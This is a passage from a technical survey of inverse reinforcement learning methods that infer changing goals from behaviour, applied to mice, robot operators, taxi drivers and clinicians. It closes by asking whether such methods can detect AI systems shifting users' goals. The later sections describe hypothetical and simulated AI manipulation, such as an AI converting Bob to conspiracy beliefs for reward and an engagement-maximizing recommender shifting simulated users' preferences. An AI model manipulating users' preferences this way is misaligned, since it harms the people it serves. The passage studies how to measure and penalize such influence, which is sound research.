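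A researcher can also change the environment. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, usually identifies it up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a matrix rank test for whether the environments differ enough. This approach is difficult to apply when the reward is changing, since a mouse may be less thirsty by the time it enters the second maze. The researcher would have to match recordings from the two mazes, for example by how long ago the mouse last drank.

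Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, the full reward can't be identified from any number of environments. For example, a mouse may be happier on sunny days, but since it can't affect the weather, this preference never influences its choices.

If the chance of switching depends only on the current mode, a mouse's actions can't affect which mode it is in, so adding 10 to every reward in the "thirsty" mode wouldn't change any of its choices. Its behavior can show what it prefers when thirsty, but not whether it is better off thirsty or sated. If switching depends on where the mouse goes, and the mouse knows this, its choices could provide some evidence, since it might avoid a place that makes it thirsty. The methods of Nguyen and colleagues and Ke and colleagues can't use that evidence because they don't model the agent as anticipating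 switches.

The most direct way to handle several explanations is to estimate them together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that play games with a partner over several rounds. Its Bayesian model estimates the player's preferences along with how much the player discounts the future, how precise its choices are, how often it acts at random and whether it tends to repeat itself. It also estimates how much the player's behavior reflects planning for the whole game instead of one step at a time. The model takes the rules of the game and the partner's strategy as given.

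Varying the stakes and the number of remaining rounds can help distinguish some of these explanations. A player that acts at random 20 percent of the time picks the better of two options at most 90 percent of the time, however much is at stake, while a player with low precision makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. A player that looks only one step ahead has no reason to change its behavior as the end of the game approaches, but one that plans for the whole game does.

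Joint estimation of preferences and precision can't separate explanations that predict the same behavior, so the answer depends on the prior. Joint estimation is still better than fixing the precision at an arbitrary value, because it carries the uncertainty about precision into the estimated preferences.

Brain recordings might eventually provide another source of evidence, but so far they constrain the reward only weakly. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same recordings of freely moving mice as Ke and colleagues and found a correlation of about 0.3 between inferred rewards and dopamine, which corresponds to only about 9 percent of the variation.

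### What an ambiguous reward is still good for

Many uses of these methods don't require the true reward. All the rewards in Cao and colleagues' formula produce the same policy, so they predict the next action equally well in the same environment. They also segment behavior equally well, because rewards affect the segment labels only through each mode's policy. In Ke and colleagues' simulation, the variant with place-dependent switching and one-place rewards recovered the segments but not the rewards.

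This is enough for a neuroscientist who wants to compare the time a mouse's behavior changed with a brain recording, or for building a simulated mouse that behaves like the real one in the same maze. Neither use depends on whether the mouse likes the water or the left turn. However, the change in behavior that the neuroscientist finds may come before the change in goal, or may reflect a change in belief.

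Some predictions about new situations are also the same under both rewards. Suppose an experimenter adds a treat for turning right at the junction, and the treat is known to be worth 1 on the same scale as the other rewards. The log-odds of going left fall from 2.2 to 1.2, so the mouse should go left with probability 0.77, whether it likes the water or the turn. This is because the treat changes the reward for an action but not where the action leads. Swapping the corridors does change where the actions lead, and the two rewards then give different predictions.

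It isn't always necessary to identify the reward fully to predict behavior. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits behavior in two environments also predicts the best behavior in a third, although the reward remains ambiguous. A researcher who wants to predict how mice will behave in a new maze could use these conditions to choose the training mazes.

Judging whether an agent is better off requires more than a reward that fits its choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about rewards learned from people's comparisons, which can produce useful policies but don't support welfare analysis unless the reward has a meaning beyond fitting the choices. Welfare analysis is harder with a changing reward because it would need to compare rewards across time. If a mouse wanted water in the first hour and rest in the second, its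 choices can show that it got what it wanted in both, but they may not show which hour was better for it.

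## Uses on data from people

Unlike a mouse, a person can tell researchers what they were trying to do. But most studies that apply these methods to people use recordings of ordinary work, which don't include any account of the goals behind it. The methods can detect a change in behavior in these recordings. A new goal could explain the change, but so could the next stage of an old goal, new information or a different person making the decisions.

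### Operating a robot arm

The robot-arm recordings to which Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM come from BridgeData V2, a large collection in which people move objects by remote control. PRISM needs a finite list of states and actions, so they first had to convert the video:

1. A pretrained vision network turns each camera image into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into 2,048 groups, which serve as the states.
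3. The same algorithm sorts the operator's commands, each consisting of seven numbers, into 32 groups, which serve as the actions.

A typical recording passes through only seven or eight of the 2,048 states, with about seven images in each. PRISM then fits its rewards and labels as it did for the mouse maze. Sheng and colleagues found that the boundaries between their four kinds of segment (approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle) were sharp and consistent across objects and settings, even without smoothness penalties.

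They chose these names by looking at the segments and report no comparison with labels from independent observers. The "grasp" segments are those where the gripper closes, and closing the gripper is one of the operator's commands. PRISM's network receives the current command as input, so it could find these segments without inferring anything about what the operator wants.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that goal switching occurs in "both biological and artificial agents". But people controlled the robot arm in every recording, so any goals in the data are human.

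### A new goal, or the next stage of the same one?

Someone who reaches for a cup, grasps it and carries it to a shelf may have had a single goal throughout, to put the cup on the shelf. Whether the reward seems to change depends on what the state includes. If the state includes only the position of the hand, the person may move toward the cup at one time and toward the shelf at another from the same state, and no fixed reward explains both. If the state also includes whether the hand is holding the cup, a single reward for having the cup on the shelf explains the whole sequence.

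Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, built this idea into their method, hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that the task has one true reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that success requires reaching a series of subgoals in order. PRISM and the other switching methods infer segments and rewards together, but HIRL finds the subtasks first:

1. Find the moments in each demonstration when the pattern of movement changes, for example when a car stops pulling forward and starts backing up.
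2. Group the moments that occur at similar places and times across demonstrations. Each group becomes a subgoal.
3. Add a record of the subgoals already reached to the state.
4. Run maximum entropy IRL with this larger state.

The researchers tested HIRL on simulated tasks. In parallel parking, it found two intermediate subgoals from five demonstrations. After 1,250 practice runs, a learner using its rewards parked successfully 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the baseline. When the researchers hid the car's speed, the learner using HIRL's rewards succeeded 86 percent of the time after 2,000 runs, and the baseline succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. In a maze with only one route, however, adding subgoals slowed learning by 60 percent.

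These results show that a record of progress can help a learner complete a task in stages. They don't show that the demonstrator's goal changed, and the method assumes that it didn't. Because the method finds subtasks first, the reward also has no influence on where the boundaries go. The method could mark a sharp bend in a road as a subgoal, and it would miss a driver's change of destination if the driver's speed and direction stayed the same.

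Interruptions can help distinguish a stage of a task from a change of goal. Suppose the cup slips out of the gripper on the way to the shelf. A switching model has a "carry" mode, in which the operator moves toward the shelf with probability 0.9, and a "grasp" mode, in which that probability is 0.1. The chance of staying in a mode is 0.95. If the operator was carrying the cup, the model predicts a move toward the shelf with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, even though the gripper is now empty. A model with one reward for a cup on the shelf, and a state that includes whether the gripper is holding it, predicts that the operator will go back for the cup. PRISM's network could learn to predict this, but only from recordings that contain enough dropped objects.

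A goal can also change within a stage. If someone asks the operator, halfway through carrying the cup, to put it in the sink instead, the destination changes but the operator is still carrying the cup. A method that labels both parts "carry" would miss the only real change of goal in the recording.

The robot data probably contain mostly stages of a task. Some of PRISM's gains from extra modes may come from images that look similar but show different points in the task, such as a gripper just before and just after it grasps an object. One could test this by using more detailed states and checking whether the extra modes become less useful, although each state would then have less data.

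### Taxi drivers and detours

The final goal is clearer in the taxi study by Nguyen and colleagues because all 59 taxis traveled between the same two points in Singapore. Their GPS traces cover a network of 193 road segments. The reward is a weighted sum of seven features, six indicating which major road the taxi is on and one measuring the remaining distance to the destination. The chance of switching depends on the taxi's speed. The researchers first tried three reward functions, but reduced the number to two because two of the three came out alike.

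One learned reward heavily penalizes distance from the destination and places a high value on the main road on the shortest route. Nguyen and colleagues interpret it as an intention to drive there directly. The other favors two particular roads, and they interpret it as an intention to take a detour. According to the fitted switching rule, drivers almost never leave the direct mode. They tend to stay in the detour mode when traffic is slow and leave it when they can drive faster.

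These names fit their example trip badly, because the driver is in the "direct" mode for most of the indirect route. The driver is in the detour mode on the slip road leaving the expressway, switches to the direct mode on turning toward the detour, and stays in it for the rest of the trip, including the detour itself.

The role of speed is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low speed at the start of this trip to the slope of the slip road. If so, speed partly indicates where the taxi is, and a rule based on the road might predict the switch just as well.

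One reviewer asked why speed wasn't part of the reward. Nguyen and colleagues gave the same answer as for tolls, that a driver can't plan around it in advance. But treating speed as a trigger doesn't show that it changes what the driver wants. A driver who always wants to arrive quickly may take a detour after learning that traffic is bad ahead, because the driver's belief about the fastest route has changed.

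The method assigned higher probability to the trips than whole-trip clustering did, though, as in the grid worlds, the score included the trips used for fitting. The better fit is some evidence that drivers' choices depend on more than a single fixed route preference. But the study has no independent evidence of when or why a driver decided to change route, and the passenger may have chosen the route.

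### Clinicians treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can develop into septic shock. Clinicians are supposed to adapt treatment as the disease progresses, and Yang, Gao and Chi (2023) model this as a change in rewards in *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*. Their method, THEMES, uses 14 vital signs and laboratory results, along with the recent highs and lows of each, to predict whether clinicians will schedule antibiotics.

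The data come from two and a half years of hospital records. Yang and colleagues wanted examples of good treatment, so they trained 100 models to predict septic shock from measurements taken before the first intervention. If more than 80 percent of the models predicted shock but the patient didn't develop it, the researchers assumed that treatment had prevented it and kept the record. This left 195 records, less than 1 percent of the roughly 25,800 visits they had classified as shock or non-shock. Some of these patients may have avoided shock under any treatment.

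THEMES then alternates between three steps:

1. Divide each record into stages according to patterns in the patient's measurements. Consecutive measurements usually belong to the same stage, but less strictly when there is a long gap between them.
2. Group the resulting segments by how clinicians acted in them, and learn one policy for each group.
3. Infer a reward for each combination of stage and policy, and use it to adjust the boundaries between stages.

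The final model has 11 patient stages and three policies. Yang and colleagues tested it by predicting clinicians' decisions in the 20 percent of records they had held out, and repeated this with ten random splits. The main score is AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when clinicians scheduled antibiotics than to one when they didn't:

| Model | AUC | Accuracy |
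| --- | --- | --- |
| One policy for everyone | 0.817 | 0.740 |
| Patients grouped by policy, with no change within a record | 0.807 | 0.748 |
| One policy per patient stage | 0.869 | 0.836 |
| Stages, then segments grouped by policy | 0.904 | 0.865 |
| Full THEMES, with rewards adjusting the stages | 0.905 | 0.867 |

The reported precision and recall imply that clinicians scheduled antibiotics at about 24 percent of the recorded moments, so a model that always predicted "no antibiotics" would be about 76 percent accurate. The first two models are slightly less accurate than this baseline.

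Dividing records into stages clearly improves prediction. Using rewards to adjust the stages hardly changes either score, but it raises recall, the share of antibiotic decisions that the model detects, from 0.78 to 0.83. These results are weak evidence that the clinicians' rewards change over time, because a clinician whose only goal is to keep the patient alive will also treat an early infection differently from severe shock. The measurements also don't show whether the patient has already received antibiotics, which could easily affect the next decision, and a stage may stand in for this missing information.

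The fourth model's advantage over the third also depends on how the researchers assigned test segments to policies. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the assignment depends on how well each policy predicts the segment's actions. If they used this formula on the test records, the fourth model had access to the decisions it was supposed to predict. The third model selects a policy using only the patient's measurements, so its improvement over a single policy is more convincing.

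### Changes over years

When a record covers a long period, the researcher may be able to treat the reward as fixed within each part of it. Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the dam on Lake Como in Italy, where the operator has to balance conflicting objectives when deciding how much water to release.

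In this approach, the reward is a weighted sum of known objectives, and the researcher wants to know when the weights changed. The method first fits a policy that imitates the operator. It then searches for weights under which no small change to that policy would increase the expected reward. This avoids simulating the lake or solving the operator's decision problem for every candidate reward.

The method finds the changes by fitting one set of weights to every possible run of consecutive parts of the record, then selecting the division that best explains the whole. With 60 parts, this takes about 1,800 fits. The researcher has to choose the number of periods in advance and decide how to cut the record into parts, and the method can place a change only between parts. Because the weights always add up to one, they show only the operator's relative priorities and would stay the same if the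 operator came to care less about every objective equally.

The same group has also applied related methods to people driving in a highway simulator and to Twitter users deciding what to repost. In both cases, the researchers grouped people by intention and assumed that each person's goals were fixed.

Decisions can also change over the years because people learn. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, study how clinicians allocate livers for transplantation. When an organ arrives, the clinicians choose a patient based on features of the patient and the organ. Hüyük and colleagues assume that the true reward for each choice is a weighted sum of these features, with fixed weights that the clinicians don't know and have to learn from outcomes.

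The model represents the clinicians' belief about the weights as a normal distribution. At each decision, the clinicians draw a set of weights from this distribution and choose by the Boltzmann rule. They then experience a reward and update their belief. The researcher sees only the features and choices, so the algorithm has to infer both the rewards the clinicians experienced and their beliefs.

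Suppose there is one feature, whose true weight is 2. The clinicians start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise in each outcome also has a variance of 1. If every outcome happens to equal 2, the mean after n outcomes is 2n/(n + 1):

| Outcomes seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believed weight | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.8 |

A drifting-reward model could describe the same choices by a growing preference for this feature. In Hüyük and colleagues' model, the clinicians want the same thing throughout and get better at judging which patients will benefit. Their model predicts that the changes become smaller as evidence accumulates, whereas changes in preferences need not shrink. But they also propose a second algorithm that assumes only that beliefs change smoothly. It can describe more kinds of learning, which makes learning harder to distinguish from a change in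 preferences.

Hüyük and colleagues apply their method to both real and simulated transplant data. In the simulations, they know the true beliefs and can check the estimates, but the real dataset doesn't record what clinicians believed. One use they propose is to check whether a new guideline has made clinicians give more weight to the features it recommends. This doesn't require knowing exactly why the decisions changed, so it can be done even if clinicians follow the guideline without believing it. Over many years, the people making the decisions also change, so a new pattern may not mean that any individual changed their mind.

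### What would count as independent evidence

These studies cover very different timescales, and none of the four below measured people's goals independently at the moments when the model says they changed:

| Study | Timescale of the change | What seems to change | Outside evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheng and colleagues | Seconds | Stage of moving an object | What an observer can see in the video |
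| Nguyen and colleagues | Within one taxi trip | Preferred roads | The destination, but not the reason for a detour |
| Yang and colleagues | Within one hospital visit | When to give antibiotics | Patient outcomes, which say little about goals |
| Hüyük and colleagues | Years | Beliefs about who benefits | Dates of new guidelines, but no record of beliefs |

The timescale of a change in behavior affects which explanations are plausible. A change within seconds is often just the next stage of a task, while learning, new rules and staff turnover become more likely over years. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a good model fit or a sensible name for a segment.

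The driving experiment by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues and the video-game experiment by Choi and Kim provided better evidence because the researchers knew the intended style of each run. But the style never changed within a run.

Researchers could easily extend these experiments by asking the driver to change style at a signal and hiding its timing from the algorithm. They could then measure how accurately a method finds the switch. They could also include runs where the driver keeps the same goal but the road gets busier, to check whether the method wrongly detects a new goal.

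When people choose their own goals, researchers could occasionally interrupt them and ask what they are trying to do. People may misremember or rationalize what they were doing, and the question could prompt them to reconsider, but their mistakes would have different causes from the model's. If the reports and the model agreed on when the goal changed, that would be much stronger evidence for the inferred switches than a better prediction score.

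## Whether these methods could recover goal shifts during interaction with an AI system

Unlike a maze, which stays the same whatever the mouse wants, a recommender system or chatbot adapts to the person using it, and its output may also change what that person wants next. Researchers who detect a goal change during such an interaction therefore have to ask whether it would have happened without the AI.

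### A decision model in which the person's reward can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced the dynamic-reward Markov decision process for this situation. It models the AI's decisions, and it treats the person's reward function as part of the state. It has five parts:

- The external states s, such as the conversation so far.
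- The reward parameters θ. Each one stands for a condition the person can be in, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- The AI's actions a.
- A reward function R_θ for each θ, which scores events as a person in that condition would.
- A transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next external state and the next reward parameter.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates a step of conspiracy content at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him yields a positive total from the third step on.

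Carroll and colleagues define an AI as influencing a person's reward if the reward changes differently, or with different probabilities, than it would if the AI never acted. Measuring influence therefore requires estimating how the person's goals would change without any action by the AI, a situation the person may never have experienced.

Their analysis assumes that T is known, and they acknowledge that in practice someone would have to learn it. Switching models are natural candidates because they already estimate how one reward gives way to another:

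| Dynamic-reward decision process | Switching model | How they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External state s | Place s | A conversation or a feed replaces the maze |
| Reward parameter θ | Mode z | θ can have any number of values and includes beliefs |
| Reward functions R_θ | One reward per mode | R_θ scores the results of the AI's actions |
| AI's action a | Nothing | The switching model needs this added |
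| How θ changes, within T | Mode transition rule | Only T depends on the AI's action |

The switching model also includes a policy for the person, which the decision process lacks. The AI's decision problem doesn't need this policy because T can incorporate whatever the person does, but inference requires it because the person's choices are the evidence about the mode.

### Adding the AI's action to the transition rule

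SWIRL's mode transition rule is P(z′ | z, s). The extension is P(z′ | z, s, a), where a is the AI's action. If x is the person's own choice, each step works like this:

1. The AI takes action a, for example by showing a list of articles.
2. The person, in mode z, makes choice x with probability π_z(x | s, a).
3. The external state changes to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, x, a).
4. The mode changes to z′ with probability P(z′ | z, s, a).

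Adding up the person's possible choices gives the transition rule of the dynamic-reward process:

T(s′, z′ | s, z, a) = P(z′ | z, s, a) · Σ π_z(x | s, a) · P(s′ | s, x, a), summed over the choices x

This assumes that the AI's action affects the person's goal whether or not the person responds to it. If only articles that people read can change their goals, the mode transition rule must also depend on x.

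In Ke and colleagues' M-step for SWIRL, the AI's action enters both the sum over choices and the sum over switches. The policy term becomes log π_z(x_t | s_t, a_t), and the switching term becomes log P(z′ | z, s_t, a_t).

The forward-backward algorithm is unchanged except that the switching probabilities now depend on the recorded AI action. If these probabilities are stored in a table, the M-step estimates each one by dividing the expected number of moves from z to z′ after action a in state s by the expected number of steps in mode z with that action and state. With two modes, 127 states and 10 AI actions, the table has 2,540 probabilities instead of 254, so a weighted sum of features would be more practical.

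PRISM needs even less modification. Sheng and colleagues allow the network's input to include any information available at a step, so the AI's action can be added. Because the AI acts before the person chooses, this input doesn't reveal the choice the model is supposed to predict.

The AI's effect is harder to determine in PRISM because the network outputs the probability of each mode, not the probability of a switch. A researcher would have to change the AI's action in the input and see how the output changes. To estimate an effect several steps later, the researcher would also have to simulate the person's later choices, because the recorded choices were responses to the original action.

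The person's policy depends on the AI's action because that action determines what the person can choose from. Suppose a reader likes politics and sport equally and clicks at random on a feed with nine political articles for every one about sport. The reader will click on politics 90 percent of the time. A model that ignores the feed's composition would infer a preference for politics with log-odds of 2.2. If the recommender later evened out the feed, the model would infer that the reader had lost interest in politics.

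### What a system that never varies hides

Suppose a video site always plays the next video automatically, which we can call action 1, and a viewer's goal switches at a rate of 0.3 per step. Action 0 would be to wait for the viewer to choose. Two hypotheses fit:

| Hypothesis | Switching rate after action 1 | Switching rate after action 0 | Effect of action 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No influence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
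| Influence | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Since the recordings never contain action 0, any given recording is equally likely under both hypotheses. Even if the researcher could see the viewer's goal at every step, a particular sequence with 300 switches in 1,000 steps would have probability 0.3³⁰⁰ × 0.7⁷⁰⁰ under both. More data would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the switch probability under action 0.

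This problem can go unnoticed because fitting a model still returns a number. In the extended SWIRL table, the estimate for action 0 is 0/0, so the algorithm keeps its starting value. In a logistic rule with a constant and a weight for action 1, the data determine only their sum, −0.85. A constant of −0.85 with a weight of 0 fits as well as a constant of −2.94 with a weight of 2.10.

The hypotheses make different predictions once autoplay is off. With two goals and the same switching rate in both directions, the probability that a viewer has the original goal after five steps is 0.51 if autoplay had no influence and 0.80 if it did. A company deciding whether to turn autoplay off needs to know which hypothesis is right.

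If the site uses both actions, the researcher can compare them. With 100 exposures to each action, chosen at random, and goals that the researcher can see, the standard error of the estimated difference is:

√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.05

A 95 percent confidence interval for the effect would then run from about 0.15 to 0.35, which is good enough to rule out zero.

Hidden goals make the estimate much less precise. Suppose the researcher has to infer the goal from one choice before the AI's action and one choice after it, and each choice matches the goal 90 percent of the time. If exactly one of the two choices is misleading, which happens 18 percent of the time, the researcher sees a switch that didn't happen or misses one that did. The apparent switching rates are then 0.37 and 0.21 instead of 0.30 and 0.05. The difference between them has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.16, and correcting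 for this also magnifies the random error:

| How often a choice matches the goal | Standard error with 100 exposures per action | Exposures per action needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0.05 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 380 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 7,500 |

These figures assume that the researcher knows how reliable the choices are. A switching method has to estimate that reliability and the rewards from the same data, which adds uncertainty. Several choices under the same goal would help, but a chatbot acts at every turn, so the user may make only one choice between its actions.

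Real recommenders vary their actions, but usually in response to the user. Suppose half of a site's users are bored. Bored users change goals with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.1, whatever the site does. If the site suggests a new topic to 80 percent of the bored users and 20 percent of the others, the switching rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 after a suggestion and 0.18 otherwise. The rate is 0.24 higher after a suggestion even though suggestions have no effect. A researcher who knows which signals the site used to detect boredom can compare users with the same signals. Without that information, the difference would appear as an effect of the AI in the extended transition rule.

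### Do the other assumptions hold?

The methods also need a list of states. A recommender comes closer to providing one than a chatbot does, since the company can log every item it showed and every click. A conversation almost never returns to an earlier state, because the text so far is different each time. Sheng and colleagues clustered images from a robot arm, and clustering similar conversations would likewise produce states that repeat. But if two requests in one cluster differ in a way that matters to the person, the model may fit the resulting difference in behavior as a change of goal.

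Researchers must also choose what to include in the state. As with the robot arm, if they leave something out, such as which articles a user has already read, a fixed reward can appear to change. Carroll and colleagues mention this choice as part of the problem of learning the dynamics.

SWIRL and PRISM assume that the consequences of each choice stay the same. For the user of a recommender, those consequences depend largely on an algorithm that adapts to clicks and that engineers retrain. A user may click on a cooking video mainly to get more cooking videos. If retraining makes the recommender respond less to single clicks, the user may stop doing this but still like cooking as much as before. A model that assumes people choose only for the current item doesn't need to predict the recommender's behavior, but it can't represent users who click to influence later recommendations.

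These methods assume that people choose near-optimally within each mode, which is doubtful for both kinds of system. A person who clicks on a misleading headline wanted the article it described, but the model would infer a reward for the article that appeared.

People also act on expectations about their own future goals. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Her first request makes sense only if she expected her goal to change, but the main switching methods assume that people don't anticipate such changes.

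Recommenders have many trajectories, but these are less similar than those of ten mice in one maze because each user sees a different feed. Pooling them gives an average effect, which can hide a large effect on a few people. If an action raises the switching rate by 0.5 for a tenth of users and does nothing to the rest, the average effect is 0.05, no larger than the standard error in the example with visible goals. Chatbot conversations are often too short to fit a separate model to each person, so analyses of them depend even more on pooling.

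A recommender with detailed logs and some random variation is a plausible place to try these methods, at least for goals that show up in clicks. An ordinary chatbot log meets almost none of the requirements.

### The closest attempt: simulated users of a recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict before deployment how a recommender would change its users' preferences. Their model belongs to the drifting family, since preferences can change gradually. Each user has a hidden internal state, which includes their current preferences. The next state depends on the current one and on the list of items the recommender showed. This is the same structure as P(z′ | z, s, a), with a hidden state in place of the mode.

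They don't estimate this rule directly. They train a neural network as follows:

1. The network takes in the lists a user has seen so far and the items the user chose.
2. It outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
3. A choice rule, which the researchers specify in advance, turns these preferences and the next list into a probability for each item.
4. Training adjusts the network to make the item that the user actually chose more probable.

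To predict the effect of a new recommender, they let it produce a list, and then they draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the user's history, and repeat. The Boltzmann choice rule also accounts for how common each item is on the list, so it handles the problem of the nine political articles.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because nobody can observe real users' preferences. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and it drifted toward preferences that the user expected the recommender to satisfy more easily. They trained on 7,500 of the dataset's 10,000 trajectories, each ten steps long. Several different recommenders generated the data, which gave it the variation that the autoplay example lacks.

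On held-out trajectories, the network predicted preferences almost as well as exact inference that used the true dynamics. It still did well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice rule. The wrong rule also made its predictions of users' choices worse, so a researcher could notice the problem in real data. The network also predicted how average preferences would evolve under a recommender that showed random lists, although the training data contained no such recommender.

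A harder test is whether it can predict the effect of a recommender that has learned to exploit users. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize long-term engagement and another with penalties for moving users away from two reference points, which were their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random lists. They then scored the items that users chose under three sets of preferences. The network's estimates can be compared with the true scores:

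| Recommender | Source of the score | Under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under preferences with random lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizes engagement | True dynamics | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes engagement | Network | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| Penalized for shifts | True dynamics | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Penalized for shifts | Network | 5.42 | 5.57 | 3.88 |

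The recommender that maximized engagement changed users' preferences so much that its items would have scored below zero by the preferences users would have had with random lists. The network gave these items a positive score. As Carroll and colleagues emphasize, it still ranked the two recommenders correctly on both reference points. But it made the more manipulative recommender look much less harmful than it was, probably because that recommender produced user histories that were rare in the training data. A company could therefore make the wrong decision if it used the network to judge whether a recommender is acceptable, rather than which of two is better.

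This is the best available evidence that a method can recover changes in preferences that an AI caused, but the conditions were favorable. The choice rule was correct in the main test, the trained recommenders had only six kinds of list to choose from, and the researchers designed the environment so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating users. They also say that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways, and that recovering those changes might require much more data. The random recommender is also an imperfect baseline, because users who see random lists are still using a recommender.

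### Goals in conversations with language models

Research on conversations has mostly tracked goals that people put into words. *OnGoal* (2025) describes a writing interface in which a language model extracts goals from each user message and updates a running list by merging similar goals, replacing a goal that the new message contradicts, or keeping both. *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025) uses an agent that compares each new query with the previous dialogue and signals when the user's goal has shifted. Both systems can detect that a user's goal has changed, but neither estimates whether the AI's last reply caused the change.

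In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) address the AI's effect more directly. They argue that people often don't know what they want until they see options. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific, such as from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". A specific wish becomes active when the AI asks about it or produces a draft that satisfies it. The user's next goal therefore depends on the AI's action, as in the extended transition rule.

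However, Kim and colleagues wrote this rule by hand instead of estimating it from data, because natural conversations don't reveal which wishes are active. The rule also excludes the kind of influence Bob experienced, because the AI can only bring out wishes that the simulated user was already disposed to have, and the user never abandons a wish.

To check that last assumption, they annotated the conversations of 75 people who had used their models for writing tasks. Only 4 of the conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference. This supports the assumption for short writing tasks, but at this rate a researcher would need about 1,900 such conversations to collect 100 with reversals.

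*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2026) comes closest to an action-dependent transition rule in conversation. Its system, PUMA, acts as a counselor for people who may want to change a habit. The client's possible states are stages of readiness, from not considering a change to preparing for it. PUMA keeps a probability for each state and predicts the next state from the current one and the counselor's action.

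On 427 turns from counseling sessions that already had a stage label for every turn, PUMA identified the current stage 69 percent of the time and predicted the next one 72 percent of the time. On a second set of counseling dialogues, these figures were 64 and 53 percent. The labels make this a better check than most studies of people have had. But PUMA could predict the next stage without having learned how the counselor's actions affect it. If stages usually last several turns, a model can score well by predicting no change, whatever the counselor says.

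Luo and colleagues tested the effect of the counselor's actions only on simulated clients. With one of the two language models they used, PUMA brought 76 percent of these clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52 percent for the best alternative. This shows that PUMA's choices work well on the simulator. PUMA's predictions also come from prompting a fixed language model, so they reflect what that model learned about counseling rather than a switching rate measured by varying the counselor's actions.

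### Three kinds of extra evidence

**Random variation.** Companies can choose some of an AI's actions at random and record the probabilities they used. This would separate the two hypotheses about autoplay and remove the false effect in the example with bored users. Rare variation doesn't help much, because a site that turns autoplay off at 1 percent of steps needs 10,000 steps to get 100 exposures. Randomizing single actions also reveals little about the effects of long sequences, such as the months of recommendations it might take to shift someone's politics. With two actions, even ten steps have 1,024 possible sequences. Finally, if a company suspects that an action changes people's goals for the worse, choosing it at random means deliberately exposing some people to that risk.

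An E-step can treat a person's statement about their goal as one more observation. If someone's choices leave two goals equally likely and such statements are right 80 percent of the time, the statement raises the probability of the stated goal from 0.5 to 0.8. But asking can change the answer. In Kim and colleagues' simulator, asking about a wish that the user hasn't formed yet can create it. People may also repeat the AI's phrasing without wanting anything different. Suppose goals switch at a rate of 0.1 after either of two actions, but people misstate whether their goal has changed 15 percent of the time after the first action and 5 percent after the second. The apparent switching rates would be 0.22 and 0.14, which would wrongly suggest that the first action changes people's goals more often.

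Researchers can test a method on simulated users, whose true goals they know. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on people. But as in the gridworld tests, success is weak evidence if the simulated goals change by the same kind of rule that the method fits. Kim and colleagues also warn that a language model playing the user may not reproduce the diversity of real people.

### A test that could validate a method

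An experiment could combine real people's choices with goals that the researchers control. Suppose participants plan a trip with a chatbot. Each has a private card that says what will earn them a bonus, either a cheap trip or a comfortable one. At every turn, the chatbot randomly either leads with an upgrade (action 1) or lists the options neutrally (action 0), and a computer then decides whether to swap the card. The participants fall into three groups:

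| Group | Chance of a new card after action 1 | After action 0 | What the method should report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | 0.3 | 0.05 | A difference of 0.25 |
| Change without influence | 0.175 | 0.175 | Switches, but no difference |
| New facts only | 0 | 0 | No switches |

In the last group, the chatbot sometimes mentions a canceled train or a new discount. This should change what participants choose but not what they want, so it tests whether the method can distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in goals. The method's input would include the messages and the choices but not the cards or the groups.

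If a single choice reveals the card 90 percent of the time, 100 participants per group with eight turns each would provide about 400 exposures to each action, enough for a standard error near 0.05. Differences between participants would increase the number of participants needed. The researchers should set success criteria in advance for the estimated difference, the timing of the switches and the number of false alarms in the groups without influence. They should also compare the method with simpler ones, such as a switching model that omits the chatbot's actions and a language model that identifies the current goal from the transcript.

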